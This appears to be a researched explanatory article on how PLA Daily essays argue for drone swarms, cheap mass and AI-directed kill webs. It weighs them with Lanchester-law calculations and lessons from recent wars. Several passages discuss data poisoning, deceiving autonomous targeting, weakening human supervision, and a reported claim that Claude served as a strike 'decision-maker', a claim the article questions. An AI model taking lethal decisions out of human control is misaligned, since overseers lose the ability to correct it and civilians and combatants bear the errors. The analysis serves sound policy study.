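# PLA Daily on drone swarms and unmanned combat

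## The newspaper, its theory pages and the weight of an article

PLA Daily (解放军报, *Jiefangjun Bao*) is the newspaper of China's Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Since at least 2016, officers and researchers have written in it about wars in which uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels do much of the fighting, often in large coordinated groups, or swarms. Analysts in the United States, Japan and Taiwan read these essays for signs of how the PLA intends to fight. The essays are first-hand evidence of what their authors argue, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA can do or what its commanders have decided. How much weaker depends on the kind of article.

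Unmanned warfare comes up in several parts of the paper. Long signed essays run on a page called Military Forum (军事论坛), alongside shorter commentaries on training and readiness. A foreign-military page covers other armies' weapons and wars. A series for the troops on theoretical "hot topics" sets out the current official line under headings phrased as questions. In the instalment of 12 October 2026, *怎么看加快先进战斗力建设* (2026) ("How to view the faster building of advanced combat power"), Long, Yin and Sun told soldiers that unmanned intelligent forces are increasingly a "key variable" in winning future wars.

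The top of the Military Forum page for 20 June 2019 lists the responsible editor, Hou Yongbo, and an e-mail address for contributors at an ordinary commercial provider. The page for 7 May 2020 has a different editor but the same address. Both pages give authors' names without rank or unit and have a column for "contending views" (观点争鸣).

The page carries real debate, within limits. Wang, Bai and Yuan's *突出主要内容搞好战争设计* (2019) ("Do war design well by stressing its main content"), an essay on planning for future wars, appeared alongside a complaint from Hu Jian, who had long worked on exercises. Hu wrote that some fashionable combat theories became distorted as soon as troops tried them on the training ground, because the theorists had adopted foreign ideas uncritically. In one series of brigade exercises, Hu reported, the attacking red force could find no weak point in the blue force's mobile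 defence. Blue soldiers told Hu that they could win even after losing their command post. Battalions and smaller units did most of the fighting, and they had arranged beforehand how to support one another. Hu concluded that a theory that holds for a whole campaign may fail in a small battle, where losing one node matters less. This is a serious objection to "system attack" (体系破击), a favourite idea of PLA theorists, which means striking the command posts, sensors and links that hold an enemy force together instead of wearing down its units one by one.

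Xu and Yang's forum article *管控好智能化风险* (2020) ("Control the risks of intelligentization") warned that enemies could poison the data military AI depends on, and that faster decisions would tempt each side to strike first. Xu and Yang also thought that cheap swarms and low casualties would make wars easier to start. Like Hu, they did not doubt that the change was coming.

### Intelligentized warfare and its vocabulary

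Most of the forum's contributors share a theory of military history in which new technology changes weapons and new weapons change armies. Wang and colleagues define a "form of war" (战争形态) as the shape that war takes in a given period, and they identify it mainly by the technology of its principal weapons. In their view, a new form has arrived only when the equipment, and then the organization of forces and the conduct of operations, have changed in kind, so new drones alone would not be enough. They count four forms so far: the warfare of blades, firearms, machines and information. The last, "informatized" war, depends on networks that link sensors, commanders and weapons.

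Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the form of war that the PLA expects next, in which artificial intelligence shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. The Chinese government's defence white paper of July 2019 placed it "on the horizon". In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), Iida Masafumi of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) found that PLA authors disagree about how new it is. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University expected a revolution like the one gunpowder brought, while Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College called intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Iida traces the split to different guesses about how fast AI will advance.

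There is far less dispute about the place of unmanned systems. An unmanned system is an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with no crew aboard, whether a person steers it remotely or its own software does. The argument for putting these systems at the front begins with speed. In April 2019 three writers, led by a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, argued in PLA Daily that AI reacts so much faster than people that it should take over command in tactical tasks such as air defence and missile defence. They would also give AI some campaign-level planning but leave strategy to people. Other authors in Iida's survey add that machines can work in extreme heat, under high pressure or amid radiation. Together, these arguments leave people in the rear to choose aims and direct campaigns, while machines go forward and carry out the tactics. The writers extrapolate all of this from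 what they expect AI to become, not from battle results.

The argument depends on autonomy, the degree to which a machine selects and carries out actions without a fresh human order. Autonomy also distinguishes a swarm, in which many unmanned systems share data and coordinate with one another, from a crowd of drones. Yang Yaohui, writing on the same forum page as Wang and colleagues, explained how this can work without a leader. Each bird in a flock matches the heading of its neighbours, avoids hitting them and keeps up with the group, and these few rules are enough to produce orderly movement.

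Chinese authors do not always use "swarm" in its strict sense. Zhang and Wang, in *当无人机拥有群体智能,会有怎样的作战优势?* ("What combat advantages will drones with swarm intelligence have?"), call a group of drones a "pseudo-swarm" (伪集群) if people on the ground fly each one separately. They rank the centralized swarm one step higher; it takes all its orders from one ground station and fails when the link fails. Chinese writing repeatedly cites American simulations in which eight drones attacked a warship with the Aegis air-defence system and an average of 2.8 got through. Ditter, in *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), quotes writers in a Chinese ordnance journal who concluded from this result that swarms can attack surface ships. Zhang and Wang's classification casts doubt on that use of the figure, because they count the simulated group as a pseudo-swarm whose only advantage is numbers.

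A few more terms recur. An expendable system (可消耗) is cheap enough for a commander to lose in numbers; American writers use the near-equivalent "attritable". In manned-unmanned teaming, crewed and uncrewed forces fight as one unit and divide the tasks between them. The kill chain is the fixed sequence from finding a target to assessing the strike. A kill web is a network that can complete this sequence by many routes, so losing one sensor or launcher need not stop it. Mission command means giving subordinates an objective and letting them decide how to achieve it. Hu Jian's blue force came close to this, with its brigade headquarters mostly coordinating and sending support while the battalions and smaller units fought.

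### From a 2016 article to a Party instruction

In *Swarms at War*, a 2017 analysis in the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief, Elsa Kania cites PLA Daily articles from as early as 5 January 2016. She cites the earliest for the expectation that autonomous combat, and joint operations of manned and unmanned systems, would transform traditional ways of fighting. By February 2017 PLA Daily was describing future battlefields on land, at sea, in the air and in space as full of unmanned weapons. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Academy of Military Science, had already anticipated war that would be "unmanned, invisible, and silent".

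China Brief records that PLA writers closely followed swarm projects at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Chen and Xu, two Taiwanese officers, judge that the United States deeply influenced Chinese research on swarm operations. They cite an August 2017 article on PLA Daily's website, China Military Online, titled with a question about how to view drone "bee swarm" operations and what to do about them. In August 2018 the newspaper ran "What Will Drone Swarm Warfare Bring?". An essay by Chai Shan, "What 'Swarm' Operations Have Changed", followed in July 2019. The 2018 title refers to the future and the 2019 title to changes that had already happened, but the arguments Iida reports from Chai's essay were still general ones about cost and survivability.

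Xi Jinping, who chairs the Central Military Commission, then took up the subject in his report to the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, calling on the PLA to "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces". The newspaper *People's Navy* ran a series explaining the idea to naval personnel, and one article from it is available in English as Zhao and Su's *Dominating the Battlefield* (2024). Its co-author Zhao Xiangang is presumably the person of the same name who co-wrote a July 2019 PLA Daily essay on unmanned combat, which suggests that people who speculate in the forum may later explain the official line.

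Xi's phrase sets a direction but doesn't specify which machines, how many, or how much autonomy. Later official texts are just as broad. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee called for faster "integrated development" of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. On 10 March 2026 a military spokesman listed intelligentization among the priorities for defence spending for the first time, as Guo reported in *国防支出首提“智能化”* (2026) ("Defence spending names 'intelligentization' for the first time"). Zhang Junshe, a military expert whom Guo interviewed, said the PLA had basically completed mechanization and made important progress with informatization, but had only just begun intelligentization.

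The 2013 textbook and the American projects came before the essays, so the essayists and the leadership may have drawn on the same sources. The dates in this sequence are therefore consistent with the forum's ideas becoming policy a few years later, but they do not prove it.

### How far an article speaks for the PLA

Iida's study is the more useful of two outside surveys for judging PLA Daily, because it rests largely on the newspaper. Iida read published arguments closely but did not use a statistical sample, and the study's notes cite at least seventeen PLA Daily articles from March 2018 to February 2020. Iida found no author who expected AI to have only a small effect on war, and found a shared belief that unmanned systems would take a leading role. There was no consensus on command, and Iida counted three versions of the term for decisions that people and AI make together.

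The agreement among the seventeen articles carries less weight because five writers each signed two of them, so the articles are not all independent, and because the editors of a Party newspaper choose what to print. When every author agrees, an outsider cannot easily tell whether they believe what they wrote or were being cautious. Disagreement is more informative because the editors did not have to print it. Where it persists, the leadership has probably not imposed an answer.

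Iida proposed watching official documents, because a white paper or a Party Congress report would probably reflect any consensus that emerged from the debate. By that measure, the importance of intelligentization is now settled. Its relation to informatization is less settled, although the formula of "integrated development" supports the view that the two are continuous. David Finkelstein, who wrote the introduction to Ditter's study, goes further, saying that PLA analysts have already determined that warfare has moved beyond informatization into the intelligent era. Chinese official language is more cautious. As late as October 2026, Long and colleagues wrote that war was still evolving towards an "informatized and intelligentized" form.

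Timothy Ditter's survey, written for the American research organization CNA under a US Navy contract, covers a wider field. It draws on writings from 2020 to 2024 in military journals, the defence industry's technical journals and official media, and on conversations with analysts who study the PLA. Ditter's central finding is that the PLA is developing autonomous swarms to help with an invasion or blockade of Taiwan. Ditter also found that Chinese researchers were working hard on defences against swarms, which they divided into detection, electronic disruption, physical destruction and camouflage.

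Ditter takes the evidence on Taiwan mainly from technical journals and a state television report on a landing exercise, with little from PLA Daily. One journal article, from 2024, describes simulations of a drone blockade around an island shaped roughly like Taiwan. Adding more or better drones did not always improve the result, but past a certain size and mix the formations could control the island and the waters around it. Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang, writing on the same forum page as Xu and Yang, had argued that war is so random that even the average of many simulated runs may lie far from what really happens. They thought simulation should be used to find patterns and diagnose problems. The blockade study is good evidence that PLA engineers are working on the problem, but it cannot show that such a blockade would succeed.

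Ditter's and Iida's studies appeared several years apart and use largely different sources, but both report agreement that unmanned systems matter and continuing debate about how to use them. Chen and Xu give a reason to take that debate seriously. In their reading, the views of PLA researchers and the actual development of Chinese swarms are closely connected and reinforce each other. This supports reading the essays as a body, though it doesn't show which essay the PLA will follow.

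The weight of a claim depends largely on the kind of text it comes from. A signed forum essay represents only its writers' views, though the editors judged it fit to print. The hot-topics series carries more authority on policy. Long and colleagues are listed at the end of their article as its drafters (执笔), and they repeat the set phrase that new kinds of forces must develop at scale, for real combat and as parts of a system. Troops are meant to learn this as the official line. That authority does not extend to the facts used as illustration, and the article gives no named source for its most striking figure on drones in Ukraine.

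Doctrine is a narrower category, consisting of the regulations on how commanders should fight. Hu Jian wrote in 2019 that the PLA was in the middle of rebuilding them. White papers and *The Science of Military Strategy* are closer to doctrine than any newspaper essay is, because institutions issue them in their own name. In April 2019, for example, three writers proposed in PLA Daily that AI be given command of air defence. The proposal fits well with Xi's later call for unmanned intelligent forces, but that call does not specify who should give the order to fire, and the proposal remains the opinion of its three writers.

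## The theoretical case for swarms and cheap mass

In 2026 PLA Daily printed several essays that together make a fairly complete case for fighting with large numbers of cheap machines. The broadest is *关注无人精确毁伤作战* ("Focus on unmanned precision destruction"), a Military Forum essay of 29 October by Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng (2026). They write that unmanned forces are rising from a supporting role on the battlefield to become the key support for system attack. In what they call "unmanned precision destruction", unmanned platforms are the main force and find the target, hit it and assess the damage. The targets are command centres, air-defence nodes and the enemy's capacity to keep fighting. Wang and Yan think that human-led methods working in one domain at a time cannot keep up with a fast war between great powers.

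Three years earlier, on 20 April 2023, an essay in the same PLA Daily forum gave a much less confident assessment, describing unmanned platforms as weak in basic performance, low in autonomy and not yet fit for a fast, fiercely contested battlefield. The machines may well have improved since then, but Wang Jun and Yan name no machine, battle or exercise that would show it. They argue from the properties of networks, low cost and large numbers.

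### From kill chain to kill web

Wang Jun and Yan want to replace the linear kill chain with a web whose parts work in parallel and can rearrange themselves. Machines at the front would process their own data, which would shorten the time to a decision. Algorithms would track each target's value and each platform's condition, and would continually regroup the force and assign tasks, so there would be no fixed formations. If the enemy destroyed a unit or cut a link, another would take over.

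Simple arithmetic, not taken from PLA Daily, shows the appeal of swarms. Suppose a strike takes four steps, and each machine has an 80% chance of surviving long enough to do its step. With one machine per step, the strike is completed about 41% of the time, which rises to about 97% with three interchangeable machines per step.

That gain depends on the machines failing independently. In *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* ("Grasp the features of how combat systems become intelligentized"), published in PLA Daily on 12 November, Sheng, Liang and Song (2026) explain why they might not. An enemy can poison a model's data, paralyse the command links or feed the sensors misleading inputs. One node's failure can then spread through the automatic decisions of the others until the whole system collapses. Three machines running the same corrupted model offer little more protection than one. Sheng and colleagues still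 recommend a web over a chain, but they want a monitoring system that detects faults and isolates them quickly.

System attack itself also has a problem. Wang Jun and Yan expect the loss of nodes to make the enemy's network collapse but not their own. An enemy with a web of its own might keep fighting, as Hu Jian's blue force said it could after losing its command post. Hao, Shao and Wang (2021), in *关注火力精打作战新趋势* ("Focus on new trends in precision-fire operations"), had already proposed countering a decentralized force by finding the source of its intelligence and striking its "machine brain". They did not explain what to strike if the intelligence is spread over hundreds of small machines.

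Hao and colleagues had already described the same move from chain to web in their 2021 essay, so the kill web was not a new idea in 2026. But they treated groups of cheap single-function drones as one option alongside hypersonic weapons, smarter missiles and large armed drones, while Wang Jun and Yan make cheap machines the material foundation of the whole method.

### Expendable machines and small units

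In arguing for expendable systems, Wang Jun and Yan say designers should use mature commercial technology and keep only what a machine needs for reconnaissance, jamming or strike. Modular assembly and 3D printing would allow rapid batch production, and common parts would simplify repair. Because no crew is at risk, commanders could send these machines into the most heavily defended areas and accept losses to open a breach.

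Wang Jun and Yan think large numbers must be combined with software that assigns targets, changes the swarm's formation and coordinates its members. They expect this combination to produce a qualitative change. The tactics they list are general: hitting several targets at once, using decoys to draw and exhaust the defence, and attacking in successive waves that mix high-end and low-end machines. They cover the roles by domain in a single sentence: platforms at sea would wait hidden in position, aircraft would keep a continuous presence overhead, and ground vehicles would manoeuvre to hold the enemy in check.

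Wang Jun and Yan want stripped-down machines, which are cheap, but they also want machines that withstand extreme conditions and navigate by camera and terrain matching when satellite signals and communications are gone. Each of these abilities raises the cost by adding hardware, software or testing. The essay contains no prices and does not establish whether the resulting machines would still be cheap enough to throw away.

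Li Zuohu and Wang Kui (2026) take a different view of what a small machine should be. In *无人化作战中的“小大”之辩* ("The dialectic of 'small' and 'large' in unmanned warfare"), a forum essay of 26 November, they argue that size no longer determines fighting power. They would pack reconnaissance, strike and jamming into one small unit and strengthen its ability to work alone. Many small swarms would join into a large system, using common data standards and modular grouping. Small, precise attacks on weak points would add up until the enemy's structure gave way.

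Li and Wang Kui also want to change how the PLA measures effectiveness. Instead of tonnage, scale and total firepower, they propose measuring how accurately a unit completes its task, how well it survives and how much it consumes to get the result. This is a sensible correction for small machines. But a commander judged on survival will be reluctant to sacrifice drones as Wang Jun and Yan recommend, unless survival is scored for the whole swarm rather than for each drone.

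Other articles from the same year apply similar thinking to people, treating the swarm as a model for organizing any force, crewed or not. A July piece on China Military Online, *打造步兵蜂群作战新范式* (2026) ("Create a new paradigm of infantry swarm operations"), proposed dividing infantry into units that act independently toward a shared aim and gather or disperse as needed. In September, PLA Daily's *激发小型作战单元动力活力* (2026) ("Stimulate the drive and vitality of small combat units") described a general shift from massed confrontation to operations by distributed nodes, with small units scouting, raiding and guiding fire on their own.

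PLA Daily's June essay, *以系统思维推进无人智能作战力量建设* (2026) ("Advance the building of unmanned intelligent combat forces with systems thinking"), treats building these forces as a reconstruction of technology, operational theory, organization and ways of thinking all at once, which buying drones alone will not achieve. This is close to the test Wang, Bai and Yuan set in 2019 for a new form of war.

### Winning by quantity

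On 17 March 2026 PLA Daily printed an essay on "winning by quantity" in swarm operations. Kevin McCauley, a former US intelligence officer, summarized it for the US Army War College in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (2026). He reports that the PLA writers appeal to Lanchester's square law, under which a force's strength grows with the square of its number of units. They argue that the pursuit of peak performance drove up the cost of developing, building and maintaining weapons, and that small, cheap machines linked into swarms could replace that approach and win through numbers.

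Frederick Lanchester was an English engineer and mathematician who turned to the new subject of air combat in 1916. Watkins, in *Lanchester's Theory of Warfare*, gives the equations. Let A be the number of cheap machines and B the number of better ones, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which one machine of each type destroys enemies. Then

dA/dt = −*b*B and dB/dt = −*a*A.

Each side loses machines at a rate that depends only on how many enemy machines are still shooting. Dividing one side's loss equation by the other's and integrating shows that *a*A² − *b*B² stays constant, where A and B are the numbers of machines on each side and *a* and *b* are the effectiveness of a single machine. A force's strength is therefore the effectiveness of one unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, and the side that starts out stronger wins.

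If a force's strength is the effectiveness of each machine times the square of the number of machines, then 200 cheap machines of effectiveness 1 match 100 better machines of effectiveness 4, since 1 × 200² and 4 × 100² both equal 40,000. The two forces would destroy each other completely, so having twice as many machines makes up for each being a quarter as effective. With 250 machines, the cheap force wins and has 150 left.

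Under the square law, a machine that costs twice as much must be more than four times as effective to be the better purchase, because a fixed budget buys only half as many. If the law holds, this is a strong argument against expensive weapons.

Whether it holds depends on how drones fight. The calculations that follow come from neither the PLA Daily essay nor McCauley. The square law assumes that every machine can find and shoot at an enemy from the start. Suppose instead that the machines meet one at a time, because the approach is narrow or their sensors reach only the nearest opponent. Each better machine now destroys four cheap ones, on average, before it is lost. The 200 cheap machines destroy 50 of the better ones, and the better side wins with 50 left. This is the linear law, in which strength is effectiveness multiplied by number, rather than by the number squared. A machine at twice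 the price now has to be only a little more than twice as effective.

The 200 cheap machines would fight to a draw if they attacked together. If they arrive in two groups of 100 instead, and the square law's other assumptions still hold, the better force has about 87 machines left after beating the first group and about 71 after beating the second. This is Lanchester's argument for concentrating a force, and it counts against Wang Jun and Yan's successive waves, unless the early waves do something the equations leave out, such as emptying the defender's magazines.

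Some weapons do more damage to a dense swarm than to a dispersed one. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* (2013) explains that Lanchester thought massed ground combat differed from air combat because a bigger army fires more but also presents more targets. A dense swarm facing an area weapon has a similar problem. If each shot destroys a fixed share of the drones in the weapon's field, the swarm's losses rise with its size. If the swarm meanwhile aims at individual defenders, then under Lanchester's equations its strength grows only in proportion to its number, while the defender's grows with the square of its number. Chinese industry sells weapons for use against swarms, including NORINCO's Hurricane 3000, a high-power microwave weapon. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) records that the state arms maker claims an effective range of 3 km against small drones and swarms. A swarm can spread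 out to reduce the damage, but its drones then have more trouble arriving at the same time.

One-way attack drones also differ from the forces in Lanchester's model because each can strike only once. Their success depends on how many remain after the defence has run out of shots. Suppose the defenders can stop 120 drones, and half of those that get through hit something. An attack by 200 produces 40 hits, and an attack by 400 produces 140. Doubling the attack more than triples the hits, so mass is still an advantage, but because it saturates the defence rather than because of the square law. The advantage ends when there are no targets left to hit or the defender buys more interceptors. The American Aegis simulations that Chinese writers often cite measured this kind of leakage through a defence.

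*Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester’s laws* (2026) adapts Lanchester's equations to represent a swarm attacking a layered defence. It uses partial differential equations, which can let a quantity vary with place as well as time, whereas Lanchester's originals reduce each force to a single number.

The calculations support a weaker claim than the March essay makes. More machines help in every case, but fighting strength grows with the square of their number only where most of them can find targets and keep firing. The PLA writers partly recognize this, since they tie the advantage of numbers to swarms that rely on interconnected, intelligent systems. Machines need a working network to share targets, and jamming could push the fight back towards the linear law.

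The essay's practical conditions are more convincing than its formula. McCauley reports that, for the writers, victory by quantity depends on cost control, mass production and logistics that keep machines flowing to the units. These conditions are decisive for one-way drones, because each attack uses up the drones that carry it out. The writers also accept that morale, command and training affect combat power and are hard to quantify. They argue that large numbers of drones make some of these factors less important, since machines do not tire or suffer stress.

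McCauley thinks the argument could lead the PLA to give less priority in its plans to costly aircraft, ships and fire-support weapons and more to cheap unmanned systems. Opponents would then have to spend more on low-cost defences. McCauley also suspects that the war in Ukraine and Iran's response to American and Israeli operations influenced the essay, although it mentions neither.

The other writings give limited support for a large shift of money. Wang Jun and Yan want high-end machines included. Pei and Shi (2026), of the PLA's National Defense University, wrote *多国动作频频,无人作战力量强势崛起* ("With many countries on the move, unmanned combat forces rise strongly"), a January article in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily. They forecast that cheap and costly drones would rise together, that saturation attacks would break through advanced defences, and that laser and microwave weapons would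 mature in the same year. On this evidence, PLA writers want to add cheap mass to an expensive force, and the March essay is unusual in presenting cheap mass as a partial substitute.

### How much to leave to the machines

A large swarm needs autonomy, because people cannot steer hundreds of machines one by one and an enemy will try to cut the control links. Wang Jun and Yan openly draw this conclusion and want swarms to depend less on orders from the rear and become better at judging the situation, dividing up targets and attacking on their own. Their essay does not cover who authorizes a strike or what happens when the software is wrong.

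The March article leaves strategic judgement, the planning of objectives and the response to sudden developments to humans. McCauley notes that other PLA authors also insist on human involvement, and wonders how much autonomy the PLA will allow. McCauley thinks tight human control could reduce the impact of autonomous weapons.

The two positions are compatible as long as people set the aims beforehand and machines carry out the tactics, but they conflict when something unexpected happens during an attack. A person can respond only if they receive news of it and can send back an order, and Wang Jun and Yan are designing for situations where neither is possible. Hao and colleagues took a stricter position in 2021, writing that for precision strikes on strategic targets, people must decide whether, when and how to strike, and AI may improve command and control only after that.

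Sheng and colleagues offer the most developed answer. They would have people exercise command before the fighting, by setting the rules of engagement, the limits of each machine's authority and the logic by which machines cooperate. Within those limits, a great many "micro decision centres" would sense, decide and act for themselves. They describe a progression from a person "in the loop", who approves each step, to a person "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, and possibly to one "out of the loop". People would end up as designers of the rules and as final arbiters. They add that the system needs more human rules and supervision as it becomes more autonomous.

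Sheng and colleagues propose safeguards to address the opacity of AI. Even developers cannot fully see how a system reaches its decisions, so a misjudgement may go unnoticed, and responsibility may be hard to assign. They want stability tests before any system enters service, records that allow people to trace a decision, and human review at set points. They also want a system to hand the decision to a person automatically when its confidence is low.

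That last safeguard would not catch a machine that is wrong but has high confidence, which is the kind of error deception is meant to cause. A forum essay in PLA Daily on 1 April 2021 described how the Allies hid their plans before the Normandy landings. They sent twice as many reconnaissance aircraft over Calais as over Normandy and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs there. The essay predicted that such deception would be used against machines as well as people once machines identified and struck targets by themselves. False data that fits a model's predictions may raise its confidence. The handover also requires a link to a human, which a swarm deep in enemy territory may not have.

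The forum had published the underlying worries by May 2020. Xu and Yang warned of poisoned data and the temptation to strike first. They also warned that AI systems meeting on the same battlefield would make one another less reliable, and that human supervision could weaken or vanish at every level from tactics to strategy. They imagined a fully automated war in which AI picked out targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers within moments. Autonomous vehicles also make scouting harder to distinguish from attacking, so an opponent might mistake one for the other and respond with force. Xu and Yang named no safeguards. The November 2026 essay repeats many of their concerns, including the fear that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for conflict, and adds technical measures and a call for international red lines.

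Xu and Yang called the race to field such systems a prisoner's dilemma because the technology is unreliable, but no great power dares to fall behind a rival that uses it. Later work partly supports this view. Ditter found that Chinese interest in swarms stems partly from seeing American advances as a threat. Sheng and colleagues want people to keep final control and warn of an arms race, but their essay also cites competition with other powers as a reason to press on.

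## Lessons drawn from other countries' wars

The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so its essayists take most of their battlefield evidence from other armies. An October 2026 South China Morning Post report, carried by The Star as *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026), called China's study of the Ukraine war the most systematic by any outside power, but added that there are limits to learning from a war one is not fighting. The foreign cases in PLA Daily range from single sentences to long technical accounts, and authors use them to support claims about cost, speed and command.

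### Drones and counter-drones in Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan and Armenia fought over Nagorno-Karabakh for six weeks in the autumn of 2020. In their Military Forum essay of 21 July 2021, *矛与盾的角力与争锋* (roughly, "The contest of spear and shield"), Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong (2021) treated the war as a contest between unmanned and counter-unmanned operations. Azerbaijan attacked Armenian air defences and ground troops with reconnaissance, armed and one-way drones. Armenia fought back with its own drones, mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles.

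Yang and Gao think the attacker has most of the advantages. An attacker can disguise preparations as civilian activity, while the defender does not know where the drones will come from or what they are meant to do. The defender therefore has to mobilize a joint force of early-warning sensors, interceptors, artillery and jammers, at a cost "far higher" than the attack. They also think that counter-drone action is more likely to escalate a war, because even jamming is a military response, though sending the drones could also be called a military act.

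To show how cheap drones are, Yang and Gao compare an American Predator, at about $3 million, with an F-22 fighter, at about $123 million, or 41 times as much before counting the pilot. But the two aircraft do different jobs, and neither price measures what it costs to stop a Predator. One of their own examples suggests that stopping a drone can cost far less than the drone is worth. They write that Iran used electronic deception to capture an American RQ-170 stealth drone in December 2011.

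Yang and Gao recommend countering swarms by using jamming, lasers and high-power microwaves, attacking the mother ships and network nodes that a swarm depends on, or sending one swarm against another. They cite a British swarm unit formed in April 2020 as an early step towards using drones to defend against drones. They expect crewed and uncrewed forces working together to remain the most effective combination for a long time.

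Yang and Gao's most detailed example is the 1982 battle in the Bekaa Valley. Israel had mapped Syria's missile sites before the fighting began. It sent drones to trick the Syrians into switching on their radars, then destroyed more than ten sites with anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The drones worked as bait because Israel had good intelligence and missiles ready to fire. The battle supports Yang and Gao's point that drones need a joint force behind them, but it is weak evidence for drones as the main force.

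The essay has only one sentence on the fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh. It does not mention that Azerbaijan won or explain why the Armenian defences failed, so the war illustrates the contest but does not help a reader judge which side of it is stronger. A PLA Daily forum essay published two months earlier, on 18 May 2021, used the same war to make a different argument, about speed. It gave the time from observing a target to acting on it as about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In Nagorno-Karabakh, drones that could both find and strike a target made the process nearly instantaneous.

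The series may not measure the same thing each time, even though it looks like a steady trend. A drone that carries its own camera and missile can attack within seconds of spotting a vehicle. Planning an air campaign across a whole country still involves choosing among thousands of targets, and the essay does not show that drones have shortened that work as much.

### Ukraine, Iran and the price of an interception

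The hot-topics article of 12 October 2026 draws on more recent wars. Long and colleagues wrote that unmanned systems carried out about 80% of fire-strike missions in Ukraine, and attributed the figure only to "statistics". They did not specify which side it covers, over what period, or what counts as a mission. If a drone dropping one grenade and an artillery battery firing a barrage each count as one mission, unmanned systems' share of missions could differ greatly from their share of damage. Their share of missions would also rise if an army ran short of shells.

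Even if the 80% figure were correct, it would be evidence for unmanned systems in general, not for swarms, because it also includes drones flown by their own pilots. Long and colleagues make a stronger case when they cite government decisions. Russia announced in November 2025 that it had formed a separate branch of unmanned forces, which suggests that its leaders expect drones to remain important.

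For swarms in the strict sense, the newspaper relies more on trials. *当无人机拥有“智慧大脑”后* ("When drones have a 'smart brain'"; Tu, Song and Yang, 2026), published on the foreign-military page on 22 July, describes a live-fire test by the Turkish company STM in which dozens of small drones kept formation, avoided obstacles, shared information and together destroyed a target. In a reported Russian test, drones crossed a zone of heavy jamming, matched camera images to a stored terrain map and found a target under camouflage netting. The article's only combat example is the American LUCAS one-way drone, which, according to foreign media, exchanged data and coordinated with others of its type. Tu and colleagues concluded that such systems were still developing from an aid into a "limited autonomous combat unit".

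Long and colleagues' best-known comparison comes from the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. They price an Iranian Shahed-136 one-way drone at $20,000 to $50,000 and a Patriot interceptor at up to $4 million, again without citing a source. At that maximum price, the interceptor costs 80 to 200 times as much as the drone. They add that the drone got through "many times", but don't say how many drones Iran launched or how many the defenders stopped.

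The ratio is for one missile fired at one drone, but a defender has other choices. Yang and Gao had already listed jamming, lasers and microwaves in 2021. Cheaper interceptors also exist. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) shows an AS3 interceptor from Merops, an AI-powered counter-drone system, at a NATO live-fire demonstration in Poland in November 2025.

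A hypothetical example shows how a mixed defence can narrow the gap in cost between defender and attacker. Suppose an attacker sends 100 drones at $50,000 each, for a total of $5 million. Patriots stop five of them at $4 million a shot, cheap interceptors stop 85 at $20,000 a shot, and ten get through. The defender spends $21.7 million, about four times as much as the attacker. If the drones cost only $20,000 each, the ratio is about 11 to one. Both ratios still favour the attacker, but they are far lower than the 80 or 200 to one when a Patriot is fired at a single drone. The attacker spends $200,000 to $500,000 for each drone that gets through, depending on the drones' price.

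The comparison also leaves out the value of what the missile protects. Suppose a drone has a 50% chance of destroying a radar worth $100 million, and a Patriot has a 90% chance of stopping the drone. Firing the missile prevents an expected loss of $45 million, far more than its $4 million price. If the target is a warehouse worth $2 million, the same shot prevents an expected loss of only $900,000, which is less than the missile's price.

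A better argument for the cheap drone is that it uses up missiles the defender may be unable to replace before the war ends. Tu and colleagues come closer to this argument than Long and colleagues do, because they describe air-defence missiles as limited in number as well as expensive. A Patriot fired at a drone is no longer available when a ballistic missile arrives. If the defender cannot replace it in time, the loss is greater than its purchase price. The case for mass therefore depends on stocks and production rates, which the October article does not give for either weapon.

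Long and colleagues draw another lesson about AI in command from the Iran war. They write that Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, combined satellite images, drone video and radar signals, produced target lists and strike plans, and played a key role as "decision-maker". Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System platform. This confirms that AI was central to the campaign, but not that Claude made decisions rather than helping the command prepare them.

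The "decision-maker" claim also fits badly with the newspaper's usual position. Tu and colleagues wrote that algorithms cannot replace people in making the final decision. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) describes this as a promise that PLA Daily has made for years and may no longer be able to keep. The Iran war has added to the pressure on this position. *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* (Liu) reports on a PLA Daily commentary that called the campaign a "turning point" and the first time AI had been part of the entire cycle of operations.

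### Who may order a strike

In the second half of 2026 PLA Daily turned to the more delicate question of whether junior commanders should be free to strike without asking. Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao (2026) had approached it on 21 June in *辩证看待精确指挥* ("View precise command dialectically"). They warned that too much battlefield data can create new kinds of uncertainty, and that commanders who wait for complete information will miss their chance. They also thought that a headquarters that can see every detail might interfere too much and stifle its subordinates' initiative. In their view, how closely to direct a unit should depend on its task, the battlefield and the ability of its commander.

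The South China Morning Post counted at least four articles on the subject from 30 July onward. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) summarizes that report and three of the articles. The July commentary called mission command the "basic mode of distributed operations" on the grounds that dispersed units will often not receive orders in real time, so they must decide for themselves in line with their superior's intent.

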